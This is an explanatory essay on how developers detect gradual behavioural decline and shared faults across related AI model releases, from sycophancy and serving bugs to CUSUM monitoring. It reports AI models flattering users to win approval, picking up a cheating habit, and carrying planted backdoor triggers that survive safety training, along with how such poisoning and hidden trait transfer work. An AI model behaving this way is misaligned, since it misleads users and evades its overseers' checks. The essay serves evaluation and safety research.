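The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI says that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward probably amplified the shift. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would therefore do well in the test because of that fault.

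Testing the changes one at a time didn't help either. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to testers' impressions, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. The greater weight on testers' impressions is probably more useful for catching the next unexpected fault, because the new tests check for one that OpenAI already knows about.

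### Faults that came and went

Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 came from the systems that run its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, the software sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
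- From 25 August, a faulty setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- A change to the way the software selected tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own evaluations didn't resolve the uncertainty, partly because they were noisy and the faults affected only some of the traffic. If a misrouted request were 20 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.16 points, which few benchmarks could distinguish from chance. Even misrouting 16% would lower it by only 3.2 points.

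Some users were affected much more than average because once the software had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send that person's follow-up requests there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted, while others saw nothing wrong. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause.

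Another reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If Claude makes an error in a program and then corrects it, a benchmark that scores only the final result will give the program full marks, but a user watching Claude work would notice the error.

The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and could depend on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for another problem hid the fault until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Privacy rules slowed the search further by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

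Anthropic responded with evaluations designed to distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on systems serving real users. But a similar problem occurred in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in the product around the model. Neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first.

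One of these was a new instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss on the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the instructions at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. The earlier passing result had depended on which evaluations Anthropic chose.

After a user had left a session idle for more than an hour, another fault deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn from then on, instead of just once. Code reviews and automated tests didn't catch it, partly because it affected only these sessions. An unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning also suppressed the fault in most of the sessions that staff ran.

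In the remaining case, the comparison did find a loss. Anthropic's tests showed that lowering the default amount of reasoning made results slightly worse and waits much shorter. It thought the trade-off was worthwhile and lowered the default, but users disagreed, and it reversed the decision after about a month.

### A habit that someone happened to notice

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

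Without that request, the check might have missed them. A developer who compares the counts of every word doesn't need to list words in advance, but then has to pick this change out from all the other shifts in word use. The rise also looked harmless, and OpenAI didn't find it especially alarming.

OpenAI can measure a change like this much more easily than an outside auditor can, because it has millions of users' conversations to count in. If 4 in 10,000 answers had mentioned goblins before the release, a 175% rise would make it 11 in 10,000, and an auditor would need about 24,000 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

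The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT offered several personalities, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same training task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Breaking the total down by personality had led OpenAI to this cause, which it could not have identified from the overall rise alone.

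The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures without that personality rose during training by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through later training on the model's own answers. It retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its programming tool.

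When models overlap in this way, an alarm about one release may come too late to keep the fault out of the next. The next model may also need to be checked for the fault even if the component that caused it has been removed. Mentioning goblins does little damage, but a more dangerous habit could spread by the same route, and it might not involve such a conspicuous word.

### Small losses that add up

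In each of these cases, somebody eventually noticed a change. A rolling baseline can also fail when each change is too small to attract attention. Suppose a developer accepts a new release if its refusal rate on dangerous requests is no more than 3 percentage points below its predecessor's. If the first model refuses 95% and each of the next five releases loses 2 points, the developer accepts all five, although the last refuses only 85%.

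| Release | Refusal rate | Loss since previous release | Loss since original model | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 93% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 91% | 2 | **4** | 2 |
| 3 | 89% | 2 | **6** | 3 |
| 4 | 87% | 2 | **8** | **4** |
| 5 | 85% | 2 | **10** | **5** |

Every release passes the comparison with its predecessor, even though the total loss is 10 points and the model now complies with three times as many dangerous requests. If the developer had compared each release with the original instead, the loss would have exceeded 3 points at the second release. Figures above the limit are in bold, and the last column is explained below.

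Ciaperoni and colleagues propose a definition of behavioural shift that has the same gap, because it compares each version with the one immediately before it. With their threshold of 10 points, a medical model that started by sending 90% of urgent cases for help could lose 8 points in each of five updates and end at 50% without any update counting as a shift. They do mention change-point detection, a family of methods that examine the whole series.

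Measurement error makes gradual losses even easier to miss. If a test's minimum detectable drift is 3 points, it will detect a true 2-point loss in slightly less than half of the comparisons. A single comparison between the fifth release and the original would almost certainly detect the total loss of 10 points.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this problem biocreep. When an effective treatment exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the existing one. They choose a margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, and the drug passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is within that margin. If each drug that passes becomes the comparison for the next trial, small losses could add up until a new drug is no better than a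 placebo.

In 2010, the statisticians Siobhan Everson-Stewart and Scott Emerson simulated series of such trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the effect of the standard drug changed from one trial to the next. For example, bacteria may have become resistant to an antibiotic, so that it works less well than it did in its original trials. A new drug that matches the antibiotic today is then weaker than the old results suggest.

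The trials offer some protection partly because they require the whole 95% interval, not just the measured loss, to fall within the margin. If the margin is 3 points, the true loss 2 and the standard error 1, a drug passes only when its measured loss is below 3 − 1.96 = 1.04 points, which happens about 17% of the time. Five such drugs in a row would all pass in about one series in 7,000. If the researchers looked only at the measured loss, each drug would pass 84% of the time, and all five would pass in 42% of series. A developer that publishes a difference without an interval and judges it by eye is closer to this second rule.

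Even the stricter rule gives less protection as tests become more precise. With a standard error of 0.3, a true loss of 2 points passes about 91% of the time, and five such losses in a row all pass about 64% of the time. These passes are correct because a 2-point loss is within the margin. But a developer can run far more prompts than a hospital can recruit patients, so precise comparisons will let through a series of real losses, each of which the developer has declared acceptable.

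Successive model releases may also be more likely than successive drugs to worsen in the same way. If a reward signal that slightly favours compliance stays in use, it could push every release towards compliance. So although the simulations give a reason to use intervals, they don't show that gradual loss will be rare in AI models.

### Adding up the losses

Factories have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect small persistent changes in a product. After each release *n*, the developer calculates

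*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *L*ₙ − *k*)

where *L*ₙ is the loss since the previous release, *S*₀ is 0, and *k* is an allowance for losses small enough to ignore. An alarm goes off when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. A gain counts as a negative loss.

With an allowance of 1 point and a threshold of 3, each release in the example adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the sum. The sum runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so it passes the threshold and sets off the alarm at the fourth release. That is two releases later than with the fixed anchor, but the allowance keeps random losses from building up into false alarms. A smaller allowance or threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

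CUSUM can also detect a decline that a fixed anchor misses. Suppose the first release improves by 6 points and each of the next four loses 2. The model ends 2 points below the anchor, which is within the limit, so the anchor gives no alarm. The CUSUM can't go below 0, so it stays there after the improvement, then rises to 4 and gives an alarm at the fifth release. If the first improvement had been only 4 points, the model would have ended 4 points below the anchor, and both methods would have given their first alarm at the fifth release.

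But if each release loses exactly 1 point, the sum stays at 0. Comparison with a fixed anchor would raise an alarm at the fourth release, when the total loss reaches 4 points.

Losses between releases can be added only if they are comparable. If the developer scores each version once on the same prompts with the same judge, the intermediate scores cancel and the sum of the differences is the last score minus the first. If the developer collects fresh answers from both versions for every comparison, the errors accumulate. Five comparisons with a standard error of 1 point each give a total with a standard error of √5, or about 2.2 points, while one direct comparison between the first and last versions would have a standard error of 1 point. If the test changes between releases, as Google DeepMind's does, the sum has no clear meaning.

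### Rolling baseline or fixed anchor

A fixed anchor reveals gradual loss well, but it is hard to keep available. The developer can store the old weights, but it also has to maintain software and hardware that run them as they ran before. Once the provider retires the endpoint, outsiders have only stored answers. An auditor can still use these if the judge changes, by having the new judge rescore them so that both versions are held to the same standard.

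An anchor can also stop being informative because the test has become too easy or too hard. Anthropic considered Mythos 5.1's result inconclusive on one test of whether a model could run an influence campaign, because the test seemed saturated and used simulated targets. Scores on a saturated test have reached one end of the scale, so further change in that direction doesn't register. Anthropic's behavioural audit may be approaching this point for some traits. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, hugobowne's summary of results for the earlier Mythos Preview, puts that model at about 1.05 for cooperation with misuse, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best. A later model can hardly improve on this, but it could still score worse, so the test may remain useful for detecting a decline.

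The older the anchor, the more intended differences there will be between it and the new model. The developer may have made the model refuse fewer harmless requests, changed its policy on medical advice or taught it to use tools the anchor didn't have. A comparison with a model from two years ago would flag all of these changes, and staff who see the same expected alarms at every release may stop reading them. A comparison with the immediate predecessor leaves fewer changes to explain, and the developer is more likely to know which one caused a difference.

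A developer can compare a release with its predecessor to find out what the latest update did and with the anchor to limit the total loss, and should set a separate limit for each comparison. In the earlier example, a developer might accept a loss of up to 3 points in one release but no more than 5 since the original, and the third release would then fail.

The developer also needs a rule for deliberate changes. If it decides that a new policy justifies 4 more points of compliance on some group of requests, it can record the decision and which requests it covers, then measure any further decline from the new level. Without a record, the developer can later excuse any decline as deliberate.

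The choice of test prompts raises a similar problem. If the developer keeps the same prompts for years, it may train its models to do well on them, even unintentionally. If it replaces them every time, it can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a persistent set and on a fresh set that reflects new kinds of request. If results stay steady on the persistent set but fall on the fresh one, the model may be fitted to the old prompts, or the new prompts may be harder. Running the anchor on the fresh set too would help distinguish these explanations.

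When a developer has to replace an anchor, it should run the old and new anchors on the same tests while both still work. If the new anchor scores 4 points below the old one and a later release scores 2 points below the new one, the total loss is about 6 points. Without that overlap, the developer would measure only the 2-point loss.

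## How related models come to share a fault

Comparing a model with an anchor can't reveal a fault that both have, however carefully the developer has preserved the anchor. Two related models may share a fault because both got it from a common source, such as their pretraining data, a reward signal, an older model's answers or the software that runs them.

### A family of four models

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model, then tunes one copy for conversation, called Chat, and another for programming, called Code. A year later, the developer tunes the same base again to make Chat 2. It reuses the reward model that scored Chat's answers during training and adds a filtered selection of those answers to Chat 2's training examples. The same software serves the base model, Chat, Code and Chat 2.

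| Where the fault enters | Models that have it | Pairs in which it cancels | Pairs that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | All four | All six | None |
| Reward model for Chat and Chat 2 | Chat and Chat 2 | Chat with Chat 2 | Either of them with Base or Code |
| Chat's own training examples | Chat, and Chat 2 if it learns the fault from Chat's answers | Chat with Chat 2 | Either of them with Base or Code |
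| New training examples for Chat 2 | Chat 2 | None | Chat 2 with any of the others |
| Serving software | All four | All six | None |

Comparing Chat 2 with Chat, the usual check before a release, can reveal only the fault from the new examples. Comparing Chat 2 with Code could reveal three of the five faults, but the developer would have to pick them out from the many intended differences.

The table assumes that a fault is equally strong in every model that has it, but serving faults often vary in strength between models. Anthropic's compiler fault of 2025, for example, could have affected two models unequally even if they ran on the same software. If a serving fault affects both models equally, the developer can find it by running the same weights on other software, or by comparing new answers with answers stored before the fault arose. A customer of a closed model can only compare answers.

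### Faults from pretraining

A fault that a base model learns from its pretraining data passes to every model tuned from that base unless later training removes it. Researchers test how often later training removes such faults by planting a behaviour in a model and then training it further on clean data.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models to have a hidden behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and even training designed to remove it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours during pretraining, using 0.1% of the data, in models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. Three were still measurable after fine-tuning and preference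 tuning, but the fourth, complying with harmful requests, was not. The simplest behaviour, answering with gibberish, persisted even when the planted material was 0.001% of the data.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed planted behaviour through a longer training process. They pretrained models of three sizes on data containing 0.1% planted material, then put them through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. They measured the share of triggered prompts that produced the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts. For the more effective of two triggers, the share was 13.1% in the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% in the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% in the one with 4 billion. For the other trigger, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The behaviour persisted more in the larger models, although even the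 largest is small by commercial standards.

Tests of general ability did not reveal the problem. The largest planted models averaged 58.5% on them after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one. The behaviour was rare right after pretraining, because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and it emerged during fine-tuning on clean data. An auditor who compared the tuned model with its base could therefore have blamed the fine-tuning data for a fault that came from pretraining.

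Models pretrained on clean data never showed the behaviour, so one of them would be the right reference, but a developer would have to repeat the pretraining to make it. The auditor would also need the trigger, because without it the models with the planted behaviour showed it in at most 0.06% of their answers.

In other experiments, later training removed or reduced planted behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that fine-tuning meant to imitate safety training cut the planted behaviour to nearly zero in a model with 6.9 billion weights, and to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference tuning switched off a behaviour planted during fine-tuning. These studies differ in the behaviour, the model and the later training, so they don't support a general rule. If later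 training removed a pretraining fault from Chat but left it in Chat 2, the fault would look new in Chat 2.

Pretraining text can also have lasting effects when nobody has planted a trigger. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on different amounts of writing about AI, then gave them identical fine-tuning and preference tuning. On questions with a well-behaved and a misaligned option, a model pretrained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time. A model whose pretraining data included about 1% extra documents about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. Two siblings tuned in the same way from the ordinary base would both choose it about 34% of the time, so comparing them would show almost no difference.

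The effect of a given kind of training text is hard to predict. Training on extra documents about badly behaved AI raised a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before tuning, but after tuning that model did better than one trained without them.

### Shared rewards and preferences

A reward model usually learns from preference data, pairs of answers with the better one marked. Developers can share either the data or the finished reward model, and a fault in either may reach every model they train with it.

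*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined four reward models trained on the same preference data. The data contained imbalances that all four could learn, and the paper suggests that reward models often rely too heavily on such patterns. If two developers used these reward models to train otherwise unrelated models, both models could learn the same tendency to flatter users.

A reward model can also introduce a bias from its own base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that, among one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion. More preference data narrowed the gap, but the base model could still have a substantial influence after training on a very large amount. A developer that tunes a new base model with an old reward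 model may therefore pass on a bias from a base model it no longer uses.

In the family of four, comparing Chat with Base or Code can reveal a fault in Chat's reward model because the developer didn't use that reward model for either of them. Removing a faulty reward does not always end the habit it caused, since later models may learn it from earlier models' answers, as OpenAI thinks happened with goblins.

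### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The developer can try to filter out answers that show a fault, but in 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from answers unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

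1. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that wasn't a correctly formatted list of numbers.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these replies. The student was a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction.
4. They fine-tuned a control in the same way, on numbers from a copy that had never had the instruction.
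5. They asked the student and the control to name their favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues also tested computer code and written reasoning as training data, and tested whether misalignment could be passed on as the trait. Nobody can repeat their main experiments exactly, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service they used for its GPT-4.1 models. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the central result in open-weight models, but its strength varied widely. They saw the strongest effects when they replaced the animals with politicians. A Qwen control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. For a few animals, the Qwen student was less likely than the control to name the animal its teacher favoured.

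A simple statistical classifier could hardly distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control's, with an AUC of only 0.53.

The method of fine-tuning can also affect whether the trait transfers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they tuned all its weights, but 87% of the time when they used the most restricted form of LoRA. Full tuning needed far more data to have a similar effect. A developer therefore can't conclude that a set of answers is safe just because one student trained on it showed no change.

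*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that traits more complicated than a liking for cats can also transfer. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names or no names. Another teacher cheated at a chess task. Its students attempted to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for controls.

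For these results, the students learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the sampled numbers. Training on sampled numbers alone also transmitted the French habit, but less strongly and only with 50 times as much data. Dubiński and colleagues say their work proves that such transfer is possible, but don't claim that it happens in commercial training.

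A student may also acquire a trait slightly different from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher instructed to prefer emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. Some other trait increased more than the teacher's own in 678 of 900 cases. An auditor who knows of a fault in Chat and tests Chat 2 for only that fault could miss a related one.

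Inspecting the answers one by one is unlikely to reveal a trait hidden in numbers, but analysing them together may. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to produce the whole set of answers. The search identified the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs. It sometimes also found the trait in data that had not changed a student at all, so a positive result justifies investigation but does not prove a fault. The method needs the original model's weights and was developed for traits that a short instruction can describe.

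Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait from the student's weights instead. This worked for nearly every student, including some whose trait didn't show in the images generated with their help.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, shows the idea. Its liking for owls equals *a*, and some feature of its number sequences equals *a* + *b*. Making the teacher love owls raises its *a* to 1, which also raises its number feature to 1.

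The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match the number feature. Each weight affects that feature equally, so training raises them equally and stops when both are 0.5. The student's preference for owls is then half as strong as the teacher's, although its training data contained only numbers. In a different model, the number feature might be *b* − *a*, and the same training would lower *a* to −0.5, making the student's preference for owls weaker than before.

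Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the general argument: under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. Let **Δ** be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let the matrix **J** record how the outputs on the training prompts respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then change by **JΔ**. If the student learns by reducing its squared error, one small step of size η changes its weights by η**J**ᵀ**JΔ**, and

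student's step · **Δ** = η‖**JΔ**‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. This requires the teacher and student to have the same **J**, which they do if they start from the same weights. A student that starts from different weights has a different **J**, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but the trait might still transfer.

The guarantee covers the overall direction of the change, not every trait, so it is compatible with the few Qwen students that moved away from their teachers' favourite animals.

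### Do teacher and student have to start from the same weights?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases. Hadley and Gultepe concluded in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) that a shared starting point is required. They worked with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in each experiment the teacher and student came from the same model. When they added random noise to that model's weights before creating the pair, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They took this as evidence that the trait passes through accidental quirks of the weights, and reasoned that two models would share such quirks only if they started out very similar. The noise experiment doesn't test that last step, because every student had the same weights as its teacher.

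Tang and colleagues tested it in an October 2026 paper. They used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families and varied what the teacher and student had in common. In their experiments, "starting weights" means the random weights a model has before pretraining. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs, in percentage points |
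|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
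| Two sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would explain. The Pythia pairs that shared only their architecture and corpus had 5,010 successes, whereas chance would produce fewer than about 586 in 95% of cases. The last column overstates the typical effect because it leaves out unsuccessful runs. Transfer between different models was usually weak, though one of these Pythia runs produced a rise of 61.1 points.

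Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. The training did little such damage in OLMo.

Tang and colleagues also had the student write continuations of ordinary text, and trained it to move its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Among Pythia models of the same size, there was no consistent advantage when the teacher and student shared a model. However, this method lets the student learn from the teacher's probabilities for the word "bear" even if the word never appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names stopped almost all the transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one. Much of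 what a student learns from a different model in this way may therefore be fairly direct information about the trait, although a filter that checks only the text would still miss it.

If Tang and colleagues are right, Hadley and Gultepe's claim that a shared starting point is required is too strong. But the two groups' measurements don't conflict, because Hadley and Gultepe studied transfer within one model, and Tang and colleagues also found that number sequences transmit a trait much more strongly within one model than between different models. The mathematical argument doesn't rule out transfer between different models.

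Other work suggests that transfer of this kind between model families is weak or absent. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on ordinary answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The student scored 9.5% on letter counting and its control 9.3%, although Nemotron could learn the task when trained on it directly. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer across base models through numbers.

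The evidence is stronger when the training data is ordinary language. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and others in which teacher models with a hidden preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. A filter and a judge removed answers that revealed the preference, yet student models from other families still acquired it. Later work found subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and people and language models could often identify them. Different models can learn what these traces mean without sharing any quirks.

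### What this means for choosing a reference

Chat is a poor reference for checking whether Chat 2 is free of Chat's faults. Filtering Chat's answers before training Chat 2 on them removes the faults that a reader or a judge can recognise, but hidden transfer is strongest when two models start from the same base, as these do. If Chat 2 acquires a fault at similar strength, comparing it with Chat will not reveal that fault.

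Code is a better reference for this purpose, provided the developer hasn't trained it on Chat's answers. A common base alone doesn't pass a trait from one sibling to another, but it may make them receptive to each other's data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Olmo 3. Steering either version towards a trait made it better at predicting numbers the other had produced under the influence of that trait. The effect was weaker than when the same version produced the numbers, and steering a model isn't the same as training a student, but the result suggests that siblings can pick up some of the same hidden signal.

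The best reference is a matched control, made by training the base on the same prompts with answers from a source that doesn't have the suspected trait. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' letter-counting experiments, the student trained on the skilled teacher's unrelated answers scored 44.1%, the control trained on the original model's answers to the same prompts scored 26.6%, and the original model scored 27.3%. A developer that suspects a particular fault in Chat could use the same design for Chat 2.

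Starting again from a new base would remove faults that came only from the old base, and it would probably weaken hidden transfer through unrelated data. But the new model could still learn faults from the same web pages, the old reward model or Chat's answers. Even a record of separate starting points may be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some public Pythia models, released as versions with different random starting weights, had started from the same ones. The researchers had to train new models for their experiment. An auditor who wants an independent reference needs to know what data, rewards and outputs went into both models, and should measure how far their errors overlap instead of assuming that they don't.

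## How far related models' errors overlap, and what can check them

A second checker adds more to the first when their errors overlap less. Suppose two checkers, such as auditors, test suites or judges, examine a model with 1,000 faults, and each misses 100 of them. If their misses are independent, the second checker misses a tenth of the 100 faults the first missed, leaving only 10 faults, or 1% of the total, that neither catches.

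Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of fault that is new to both. Both then miss the same 50 faults. Each also misses 50 of the other 950 by chance, and about 3 of those coincide. About 53 faults, or 5%, are therefore missed by both. The second checker catches only about half of what the first missed, instead of nine-tenths.

Researchers often express this overlap as a correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both checkers always err together. If each checker misses a share *p* of the faults, then

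share that both miss = *p*² + ρ × *p*(1 − *p*)

In the example with a common cause, ρ is about 0.47. With *p* still at 10%, both checkers would miss 2.8% of faults if ρ were 0.2 and 8.2% if it were 0.8.

### Programs written separately that failed together

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently, an assumption software engineers argued about long before language models.

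Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate program they trusted.

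The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed.

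Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

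The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students. They argued that the programming process had been too casual and the program too small, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair.

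In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue against counting identical faults, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, tested for independence and also rejected it. Knight and Leveson give only their own side of the dispute, but their statistical point seems right. It also applies to language models, since two models can give the same harmful answer for different reasons.

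Voting still helped a great deal. Groups of three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, so anyone who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated how safe the groups were.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. In another, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

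Being related increased agreement only a little. In the larger dataset, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8. In the smaller dataset, which lacked consistent records of architecture, sharing a developer added only 2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there, with two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing about 14 points more often than two average models.

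Models with different names and developers can also be related. Text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of similarity, κ*p*, that also uses the models' probabilities. To calculate observed agreement, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages these sums over all questions. Each sum is the chance that the models would agree on that question if each picked an answer at random according to its own probabilities.

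Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and every question has *m* options, then

expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*m* − 1)

κ*p* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

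Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ*p* is about 0.42. A κ*p* of zero would mean they agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy, and a negative value would mean they agree less often.

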